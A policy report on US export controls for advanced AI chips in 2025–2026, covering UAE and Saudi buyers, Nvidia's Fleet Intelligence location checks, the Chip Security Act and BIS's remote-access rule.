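The US would lose very little if Nvidia published its firmware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies that treat open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols as necessary for independent verification. If outsiders could rebuild the published code and obtain the same fingerprint, the host could look for a hidden licence check in an update before installing it. Attackers could study the code too, but a sound system should not depend on keeping it secret. Nvidia might object more strongly than Washington, since competitors would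 learn how its chips work. Publication would not show that the circuits match their published description, and Nvidia would still decide which updates to sign.

If the US insisted on renewable permissions anyway, longer ones would do the least harm to honest buyers. A 90-day permission would give the two governments time to settle a dispute before a hospital lost its computers, provided that the chips could also keep working after a power cut, which Petrie's main design would not allow. But smuggled chips would then also work for up to 90 days instead of three. The US could instead slow the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes adjustable limits on AI performance. The hospital's other programs might keep running, but a buyer whose business is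 AI would still depend on whoever set the limit.

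## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted and resisted, May 2025 to December 2026

Gulf buyers have good reason to ask who could withhold the keys to their data centres, but no Emirati or Saudi official appears to have objected publicly to attestation or outside key control. Nor do the three companies most involved appear to have done so: G42, which leads the UAE's AI plans; Humain, a Saudi company backed by the government; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. Their recorded disagreements with Washington were about who could own the chips, how many they could buy and how long their permission would last.

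### Large announcements, few terms

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments agreed on an AI partnership. The partnership included a one-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The department said the project would meet "robust US security standards" but did not publish the standards or the number of chips involved. Fortune (2025) reported that the governments were discussing exports of 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

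That division was also a form of control. American operators must obey US law wherever their servers are, and they hold customer records that a location check cannot provide. Under the proposed split, the US would have had this influence over 400,000 of every 500,000 chips without altering any of them.

The UAE accepted close supervision from the start. Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, promised in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations would keep American technology in a "Regulated Technology Environment". This meant physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, outside validation and active oversight by both governments. He said this was not new, pointing to the American weapons his country operates and to its nuclear power programme. The nuclear comparison is a good one, because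 in 2009 the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel at home in return for American nuclear cooperation.

In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced that it would first supply Humain with 18,000 GB300s, chips from its Blackwell generation, without publishing any security terms.

The licences were then delayed. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American officials feared Chinese access to the chips and were unsure about selling directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42. The delay is therefore evidence of American doubts about the buyer, not of Emirati objections to the terms. The working group that the two governments had promised to set up within 30 days did not meet until 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*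 (2026).

### American operators first

The first new licences went to American companies. Microsoft received its licences in September 2025, for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Licences from the Biden years had already let it install the equivalent of 21,500. The actual number of chips under the new licences is much smaller than 60,400, because Microsoft is supplying GB300s, each of which does the work of many A100s. The company called the safeguards in the licences "updated and stringent" but did not list them.

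In October 2025, BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers with projects in the UAE, as Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported. It approved none for G42. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to house the most advanced chips safely and also to own them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. This is the clearest public disagreement between a Gulf buyer and Washington. G42 argued that its security measures justified ownership and did not ask for lighter ones.

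Some of those measures dated from 2024. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In close consultation with the US and UAE governments, the two companies also signed a binding agreement covering physical and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks. TNW adds that the agreement let Microsoft audit how G42 used the technology. This is the best-documented removal of Chinese equipment in the Gulf, and it came through a private investment. None of the official announcements of the later chip approvals sets out a ban on Chinese equipment, though the unpublished terms may contain one.

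### The authorisations of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy chips of their own, up to a limit described as "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the limit applied to each company or to both combined.

Electricity use gives a rough check on whether the approval covered 35,000 GPUs for each country or for both combined. Just Security calculated that the approval would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain announced a plan with Nvidia in October 2026 for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or 3.1 kilowatts per GPU including supporting equipment. At that rate, 35,000 GPUs would need about 109 megawatts and 17,500 would need about 54. Newer chips may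 draw more power, so the match is not exact, but it clearly favours 35,000 for each country.

G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier talks, and the authorisation covered about a third of one year's request. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, and the authorisation covered 6% of that total.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance continuously. It did not say what both buyers had to report, whether American inspectors could visit or whether the chips' location had to be verified. G42 said its chips would run in the Regulated Technology Environment, under BIS guidelines, which suggests that the audits Al Otaiba had described would apply. Humain seems not to have published equivalent rules, so much less is known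 about what Saudi Arabia accepted.

The terms also included investment. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match what it built in the UAE with equivalent building in the United States.

The timing has drawn criticism for a different reason. Just Security points out that Sheikh Tahnoon had earlier paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and his envoy, Steve Witkoff. When Democrats raised the purchase at a hearing, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, denied that it had given the UAE access to technology it could not otherwise have had. There has been no finding of improper conduct, but the episode is one more reason not to assume that better security alone changed minds in Washington.

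### G42 offers to be watched

In February 2026, G42 announced plans that went well beyond audits. It intended to build a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous, verifiable record of where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It also planned to track computing use cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The UAE had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, in January, and G42 wanted other members to copy the system.

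Recording tokens comes close to checking what a chip is computing. Depending on the design, the record might show only how busy a customer's model was, or it might reveal something about the work itself. G42 did not say whether the US government would see individual records or only totals, or who would hold the keys protecting them.

Helberg told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's Emirati clusters improperly, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. He called it a voluntary pilot, which is accurate because no published rule required it, but G42 had an obvious motive to volunteer because it still needed American approval for most of the chips it wanted. G42 had only announced its intention to build the monitoring into its data centres, so TNW goes too far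 in writing that it did so that month.

Every feature G42 described would report information. The company did not offer the US a way to stop its chips or withhold keys. The public record does not show whether G42 refused to discuss such powers or American officials never asked for them.

### Licence-free chips, with an expiry date

Washington made its largest concession on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to American technology, alongside India, South Korea and many European states. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The same applies to G42, its cloud computing subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned Emirati companies do not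 qualify as government agencies. MGX still needs licences, although BIS said it intended to review applications involving the fund favourably.

BIS can most easily impose a condition on a particular buyer, such as monthly location checks, through a licence. By exempting G42 from licensing, BIS gave up that opportunity for each new shipment. The published rule attaches no location check, attestation requirement or key control to the exemption.

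The US government kept a different form of leverage, because G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027. Under the rule, they are expected to become US companies by then; if they do not, they must apply to keep their status. The American companies on the list have no such deadline. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and could presumably ask for new safeguards first. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence for nine months, but a company planning data centres that will take years to build has to plan for the possibility that the approval will lapse.

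BIS gave mainly military and diplomatic reasons for the change. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites Emirati efforts to prevent diversion and a renewed promise to match investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not mention G42's tracking system. The offer may have helped, but the stated reasons suggest that the UAE's support for the war and its investment promise mattered at least as much.

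G42 welcomed the decision as a milestone. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option is a new US-based company. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has announced a decision.

If G42 became US-owned, BIS could still rewrite its list of exempt companies. TNW is therefore too optimistic, from G42's point of view, when it argues that ownership would turn a licence into "a property right" that needs no renewal. G42 would also have to obey American orders directly, which would reduce Washington's need for technical controls on the chips G42 runs. By accepting US ownership, G42 would concede more than any location check would require, but it would gain a much stronger claim to future supplies.

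### What Gulf officials have said about sovereignty

The closest thing to a formal reservation came at the working group's first meeting. According to the State Department's account, quoted by The National, Emirati officials wanted to bring the country closer to American technology and standards while preserving its sovereign decision-making. Sovereign decision-making could include key custody, but it could equally refer to foreign policy or trade with China, and the wording comes from an American summary of what the Emiratis said.

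In January 2026, G42 launched "Digital Embassies", an arrangement for governments that want to run AI on infrastructure abroad while keeping full legal authority and control over their data, systems and policies (G42, 2026). G42 would find that hard to promise if a third government could switch off the chips or hold back the keys. The company therefore also has a commercial reason to resist both controls, and a customer might well ask about them, but G42 has not made this argument itself.

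The UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, has been more combative. According to TNW, he dismissed American security hawks who say chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China. He objected to suspicion of the UAE and did not criticise any technical control.

Most claims that Gulf buyers are wary come from analysts. CSIS predicts that governments and companies in several regions, including the Middle East, may look for other suppliers as concern about American oversight grows. The prediction is reasonable, but CSIS does not cite a Gulf buyer who has said so. American think tanks and lobby groups understandably often describe what foreign customers ought to fear, and when these descriptions are repeated, they can be mistaken for the customers' own statements.

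The Gulf buyers' public silence is weak evidence that they were content, however. BIS was still negotiating the details with G42 and Humain when it announced their approvals, and a company waiting for a licence has good reason to keep its objections private. The safest conclusion is that Gulf buyers publicly accepted extensive reporting, and that outsiders cannot tell whether they refused anything stronger.

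### The F-35 precedent

The UAE has objected to American terms before. In January 2021 it agreed to buy 50 F-35 fighter jets as part of a $23 billion package that also included armed drones. That December it told Washington it would suspend the talks, and an Emirati official cited "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis".

The official did not specify the restrictions. Press accounts at the time described limits on how and where the UAE could use the jets, and precautions against Chinese spying that Emirati officials thought too burdensome. American officials also worried about Huawei equipment in the UAE's mobile network. The UAE embassy said the talks might reopen, but in September 2024 an Emirati official said he did not expect them to.

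The UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France less than two weeks before it suspended the talks. The head of its air force described the Rafales as an addition to the F-35s, but the order still made it easier for the UAE to wait.

The precedent is useful for judging one kind of demand, a renewable permission that every chip would need in order to run. The UAE gave up the most advanced fighter on the market rather than let Washington decide how it used an expensive machine after paying for it, and it would object to such a permission on much the same grounds. American negotiators should not assume that because the UAE accepted audits, it would also accept an off switch.

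The comparison with the F-35 is much weaker for the controls that the UAE has actually accepted. The F-35 restrictions limited what the Emirati air force could do, while the published chip terms mostly concern Chinese access. G42 can obey them and still run whatever it likes for the UAE government. Chips also arrive in batches, so a buyer can take 35,000, see how Washington behaves and bargain over the next delivery. An air force that chooses a fighter depends on the manufacturer for parts and software for decades.

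American companies can also run chips on Emirati soil and sell the computing power to local customers, which gives the UAE much of the benefit without ownership. Fighter jets offer no similar arrangement. No French company could replace Nvidia's chips for the UAE on the scale that Dassault could replace the F-35. The obvious alternatives are Chinese, and buying them would put the UAE's supply of American chips at risk.

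The dispute over Huawei's equipment was unresolved when the F-35 talks stopped. Less than three years later, G42 removed Huawei from its own operations to secure Microsoft's investment and access to American technology. The two cases concern different networks, but they suggest that the UAE was willing to give up more for AI than for the jet.

CSIS makes a similar comparison using Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or stepped back from buying F-35s. It cites both worries about American control through the jet's software and rising costs, so these cases cannot show how much the worries about software mattered by themselves.

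### Why the Gulf states accepted the terms

G42 gave up little by accepting the terms compared with what it gained. Its clusters will mostly serve customers that Washington has no wish to exclude, so proving this is a small concession. If G42 had refused, American operators would still have received their chips, and G42 would have remained a landlord, the position it was trying to escape in October 2025.

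The UAE also depends on the US for defence as well as computing. TNW notes that Iran has threatened the OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the July exemption was a reward for the Emirati role in the war. A government that relies on American weapons and cooperation to protect its data centres may reasonably worry less about American software inside them. Saudi Arabia is in a similar position, though its officials have said even less about their reasons.

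Personal and official ties also make refusal less likely. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. That gives both companies some protection from a change of management at Nvidia. It also means a dispute over a location check could spread to defence or investment, which is a good reason to settle it quietly.

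### How the November 2026 measures reach the Gulf

The two new measures of November 2026, BIS's rule on remote access and Nvidia's location requirement, probably apply to both G42 and Humain, though neither measure singles them out.

The remote-access rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and the July exemption does not protect G42 from it. When BIS exempted G42 and the others, it said that approval would not override the end-use and end-user restrictions in Part 744 of the export regulations, and the new rule is in that part.

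Suppose Core42 rented the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. At about 15.8 million TPP, the contract would exceed the rule's limit of 12 million, and Nvidia would need a licence to send more chips to that data centre if it knew of the arrangement. The limit is low for companies of this size, at roughly 2% of the 35,000 chips in G42's first authorisation, even if a GB300 counts as no better than an H100. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS adds together data centres that share work as a single system, so dividing a Chinese customer's work between linked sites in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would not avoid the limit.

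Existing contracts above the limit need a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Without one, the data centre may face restrictions on future exports. G42 should have little difficulty getting licences if it has cut its Chinese ties as thoroughly as Helberg believes. Humain has published too little about its customers for outsiders to judge whether it would have difficulty.

Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds based outside the US, and their Fleet Intelligence checks are meant for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Core42 and Humain both sell computing power, so they are neoclouds in the ordinary sense. Nvidia could still decide that a large government-backed company is not a neocloud, or accept G42's own tracking system instead.

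| Buyer | Needs a licence for advanced chips? | Does the remote-access rule apply? | Does Nvidia's location requirement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Yes | Probably not, as they are not cloud companies |
| G42 and Core42 | Not until 6 April 2027 | Yes | Probably, while they remain non-US companies |
| MGX | Yes, with a favourable review | Yes, for a data centre it supplies | Depends on who runs the data centre |
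| Humain | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The eight listed American companies in the UAE | No | Yes | No |

The location requirement would change more for Humain than for G42. G42 already promised in February to verify where its chips are, and Fleet Intelligence would make one part of that promise compulsory. Humain has made no comparable public offer. It also plans to install its first GPUs, about 27,000 of them, in stages from the end of 2026, so it could face the requirement almost as soon as they arrive.

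Neither G42 nor Humain appears to have commented on either measure by 5 December. Two weeks earlier, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment had told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to compliance and end-use checks. Gulf buyers may have expected the same. G42 also has a reason to wait, because Nvidia's requirement may no longer apply to it if it becomes a US company by April.

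## Congress and Nvidia move towards compulsory location checks, December 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which Core42 and Humain may soon have to run, began as an optional service in December 2025. Nvidia told Wccftech, a hardware news site, that it had until then demonstrated its location technology only in private. Within a year Nvidia had decided to make the software compulsory for some foreign customers, and the Chip Security Act was close to being added to Congress's annual defence bill.

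### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia GPUs. The agent records the chips' usage, power draw, temperature, errors and software versions. It sends this data to NGC, Nvidia's online platform, where the customer can view all its chips together or by "compute zone", a group of servers at the same site.

Nvidia announced the service as a way to save energy and avoid breakdowns, without mentioning smuggling. The agent could read information but could not change a chip's settings, and Nvidia promised to publish the agent's code so that customers could inspect it. Nvidia repeated in the announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

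In a statement to Wccftech, Nvidia described the software differently, calling it "location verification technology" that could indicate the country where a chip was operating. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* notes that the news followed press allegations that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models on Blackwell chips. Nvidia still said that customers could choose whether to use the feature.

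Nvidia has published little about how the software estimates location. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that it uses network data and system settings instead of satellite positioning. In December 2025, an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. A ping check works on the same principle.

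The check is easy to fool if a machine other than the chip can answer it. Suppose the Malaysian company's chips are now in Shenzhen, and their new owner runs the agent there but routes its traffic through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia would see a Malaysian internet address, and if it timed only the connection to the rented server, the delay would look local too. The trick fails if Nvidia times a reply signed by the chip, because the signal then has to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 25 ms. Nvidia has not explained which of these two delays the software measures.

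Nvidia added attestation to Fleet Intelligence when it made the service generally available for free. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects a signed report from each chip and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. This works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but it cannot prove that they are the chips sending the data. The agent's code is public and runs on a machine the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could probably alter it to report H100s as present after they had been moved out of the building.

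### The Chip Security Act passes its committee

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that on-chip mandates were untested and possibly infeasible. This objection applied to only part of the Chip Security Act, because the July 2025 draft posted by the House Rules Committee already let companies use audits or certifications instead, neither of which requires changing a chip. But Commerce would decide which methods to accept from each company, so the association could not be sure that its members would avoid on-chip checks.

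The Super Micro case gave supporters of the bill a strong example. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor over shipments that allegedly went through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, people inside the company were helping to break the law, and more paperwork from the seller would probably not have caught the shipments. A location check might have caught them if someone other than the seller had made sure the servers were enrolled.

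On 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to none, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, credited technical help from the administration and feedback from industry in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The industry had therefore won changes to the bill.

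*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the approved text. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as China. Companies would have to tell BIS if they found signs of tampering, or if a mechanism still could not show this after a reasonable time for repairs.

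Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that the text allows "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. An owner who knows the date of a visit can borrow chips to fill the racks. This is a weakness, but the quoted wording would not stop Commerce from asking for unannounced visits when it writes the rules.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS, a small agency, would need ten more employees to carry out the act, at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. The new employees would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

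The office put the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but this figure covers only the cost of giving information to Commerce. Nobody is entitled to an export licence for these chips, so the office does not count licence conditions as a mandate on business. The estimate therefore leaves out the cost of the checks, one of the industry's main worries.

### A weaker duty and more room for host states

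In June, Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the House's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows what the bill's sponsor was willing to accept by then, although negotiators may choose different wording for the final law. The amendment would follow the timetable below.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
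|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce decides whether to make those mechanisms compulsory | Two years after the study | December 2030 |

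Two small changes weakened the version the committee had approved in March. The March text required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they match the recommendations Commerce has made to Congress, so the department would largely define its own duty. If it recommended audits for most countries, audits would satisfy the requirement.

The other change is that the March text required the final rule to make companies report failed checks to BIS, whereas under the June text the rule "may" do so. Commerce could therefore set up worldwide location checks without requiring a Malaysian company, for example, to tell BIS that its chips had stopped responding, unless the company's own licence required it. This would remove much of the point of checking, since a missed reply is most useful as a lead for investigators.

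The second stage also became less certain. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to impose any stronger mechanism it found appropriate, but the March and June texts would let it decide not to. Its study would have to consider whether each method slows the chips or creates new security flaws, which were two of the industry's complaints. The June text no longer mentions workload checks or the alteration of illegally acquired chips. However, it would have Commerce study any suitable method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", so the department could bring both back if it chose to.

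Commerce could still waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals. But it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven in the July 2025 draft. The June text keeps the clause under which the law does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, and it expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

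Host states gained more from the June text than from earlier versions. It would require Commerce to explain how the rules apply in countries whose laws protect privacy or require certain data to stay in the country, and to be flexible where those laws require it. For example, a data centre that could not lawfully send its location records abroad might accept audits instead.

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a certification from a German cloud company but require regular pings from a Malaysian one. The July 2025 draft had reserved certifications for American companies and their subsidiaries, while the June text adds any other company that Commerce considers reliable. However, the conditions for using certification still mention only American companies, so it is unclear how a foreign one would qualify. This flexibility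 would help Commerce accommodate an ally, but it would also let it treat two host states with similar laws very differently.

Chow reported that senators planned in July to add two other bills, alongside the Chip Security Act, to their own version of the defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

### November 2026

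Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Nvidia's troubles in November to the push for chip legislation.

On 12 November, MIT Technology Review published Representative Foster's account that Nvidia had privately called the bill's checks feasible. Foster supports the bill and was recalling conversations that left no written record, so his account does not prove what the company believed, but it fits what Nvidia had already built. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

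Foster also told the magazine that he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily. The bill's strictest option, a ping check, would make a chip signal its location when it came online. An optional tool cannot locate a smuggled chip, because a smuggler would not install it.

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule followed in the middle of the month. It addressed Chinese customers' remote use of chips in other countries, which location checks cannot prevent. If the Malaysian company rented 800 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers, it would provide them with about 12.6 million TPP, and its supplier would need a licence for further shipments to that data centre. Renting them 750 would provide about 11.9 million, just under the limit.

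Fleet Intelligence would not help much here. It can show that chips are busy, but the figures Nvidia lists do not identify the customer using the chips. BIS and Nvidia would still have to rely on the cloud company's customer records, and a dishonest company could hide a Chinese parent behind a local subsidiary, much as smugglers have used shell companies to buy chips.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia would also continue to inspect customers' sites.

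That coverage is modest. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, although the estimate is uncertain. Nvidia did not say how many of the covered GPUs were outside the United States or belonged to neoclouds. It tested an early version of the service with customers including Lambda, an American cloud company that is not subject to the new requirement.

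In the same announcement, Nvidia said it was applying the remote-access rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It said it trusted Congress to decide, with the administration, which chips China could buy and how many. The company also created the position of chief compliance officer and arranged for its chief security officer to report directly to the chief executive. Reber was chief security officer when he wrote the 2025 post.

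The announcement named Huang as chief executive again, less than two weeks after Colette Kress had spoken for the company as his interim replacement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, noted that the news came just before Huang was due to face Congress. Given the timing, Nvidia probably wanted him to have something to offer, and nothing in the announcement suggests that a recent technical advance had made the checks possible.

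### Huang's testimony and the defence bill

Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and he testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators from both parties asking him about smuggled chips, Megaspeed and his relationship with Alice Huang. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, complained in his opening speech about Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

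In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, the company had promoted the same software as a way to keep data centres running and declined to say whether it could stop smugglers. The testimony shows that Nvidia now wanted Congress to judge the tool by its use against smuggling, but not that Nvidia had designed it for that purpose from the start.

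Huang also said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. He promised to cooperate with any government investigation.

That defence explains why lawmakers want a check that does not depend on what the seller believes. If Nvidia trusted a buyer that was diverting chips, screening customers before the sale had failed, and only evidence gathered afterwards could have revealed the diversion. Huang's statement supports the case for technical checks to that extent, but he did not mention the Chip Security Act, kill switches or backdoors, or say whether he would accept a legal requirement to check where chips are.

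The bill advanced on the day of the hearing. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott had backed the package of chip bills for the first time. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval negotiators needed to add three export-control bills to the NDAA. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

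Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law as part of this one. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. They could still adopt the March or June wording on failed checks, or write their own. Their choice would matter more to BIS's investigators than whether the law called a mechanism "on-chip".

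### Did Nvidia reverse its 2025 position?

Nvidia's requirement is narrower than the law Congress was considering.

| | Nvidia's tool in December 2025 | Nvidia's requirement of November 2026 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Non-US neoclouds | Exporters of covered data-centre chips |
| Accepted methods | The software | The software, alongside Nvidia's inspections | Audits, certifications, pings or others that Commerce accepts |
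| Who receives the information | The customer and Nvidia | The customer and Nvidia, with BIS audits in view | Commerce, which may keep a register |
| Power to disable chips | None | None announced | Commerce has no duty to require it |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Not announced | Penalties under export-control law |

In August 2025 Reber accepted software features if customers knew about them, agreed to them and controlled them. Fleet Intelligence is software, and Nvidia has disclosed it more fully than most products by publishing the agent's code. The software cannot switch off or slow down a chip. Nvidia has not changed its position on kill switches and backdoors.

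Nvidia has abandoned the condition that such features be optional, at least for non-US neoclouds. The software exists partly to satisfy a government agency, and a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips may have little room to refuse it. For that customer, it makes little practical difference whether Nvidia or Congress wrote the requirement. Nvidia could reply that a customer consents when it signs a contract, and that a supplier's terms are different from a government mandate.

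User control is harder to judge. In December 2025, Nvidia described the data as "customer managed and customizable". An audit tool is of little use if the audited company can choose what to leave out, so Nvidia will probably have to restrict that choice or accept weak evidence. The agent also collects much more than a chip's identity and location, and sends Nvidia power and temperature figures. The CAIS Action Fund considered such figures more intrusive than a location check, and Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds can withhold them.

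The change is therefore a partial reversal, limited to compulsion and to one group of customers. It also suits Nvidia, because if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Commerce might accept the company's existing Fleet Intelligence system as a ping check or as another reliable method. Nvidia would then be checking its own customers, whereas CSET would prefer an independent operator.

The requirement leaves an obvious gap for smugglers because it applies only to cloud companies that identify themselves as such. The smugglers in the cases so far reportedly bought through intermediaries and front companies, and a shell company that claims to be a university supplier or a software firm would not be covered. The Chip Security Act would also cover chips sold to those buyers, which is the best argument for passing a law even though Nvidia has acted on its own.

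Nvidia's announcement does not set a deadline for neoclouds to comply, specify whether the requirement covers chips they already own, or set a penalty for refusing. Nvidia could decline to sell more chips to those that refuse, which would matter to a neocloud that wants to expand, but much less to a front company that has already received its only order.

Nvidia has also not said whether it has agreed to give BIS occasional reports or continuous access to the data. The phrase "for BIS audits" suggests that customers will produce reports when officials ask, and the software can already generate them. But the data is also on Nvidia's own platform, so officials might instead ask Nvidia for regular access. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would probably tolerate occasional reports more easily than continuous American monitoring of its data centres.

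## Whether vendors and buyers can refuse: US legal power and rival chips

Nvidia can demand location checks from a neocloud because the neocloud wants more chips. The US government has similar leverage over Nvidia, which needs a licence to ship advanced chips to many of its foreign customers. Critics of strict controls, including CSIS, argue that this leverage will shrink if the US uses it too freely, because foreign buyers will turn to suppliers outside American control.

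### What BIS can demand from a vendor

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS attach conditions to export licences, and no company has a right to a licence. In its May 2026 estimate for the Chip Security Act, the Congressional Budget Office therefore did not count new licence conditions as a mandate, or enforceable duty, on private companies.

The office did find one mandate in the bill. Companies that help produce, sell or transfer the chips but do not need a licence themselves would have to give Commerce information on request. The office also expects BIS to refuse more licences under the Act, but thinks very few additional people or companies would be penalised for breaking export law.

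Courts don't have to follow this budget classification, but a vendor's legal position is weak for much the same reason. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A vendor could still argue that a condition exceeded the powers Congress gave BIS or violated the Constitution. Neither argument looks promising against a location check, which is clearly related to diversion. A vendor would have a stronger case against a compulsory kill switch.

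BIS can also move quickly. It filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million TPP limit and on how BIS adds linked data centres together. The law firm also says the rule's assertion about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November is "contestable". Their owners could point out that BIS had said since 2009 that selling remote computing was not an export. Companies are in a stronger position when they contest penalties for past deals than when they seek permission for new ones.

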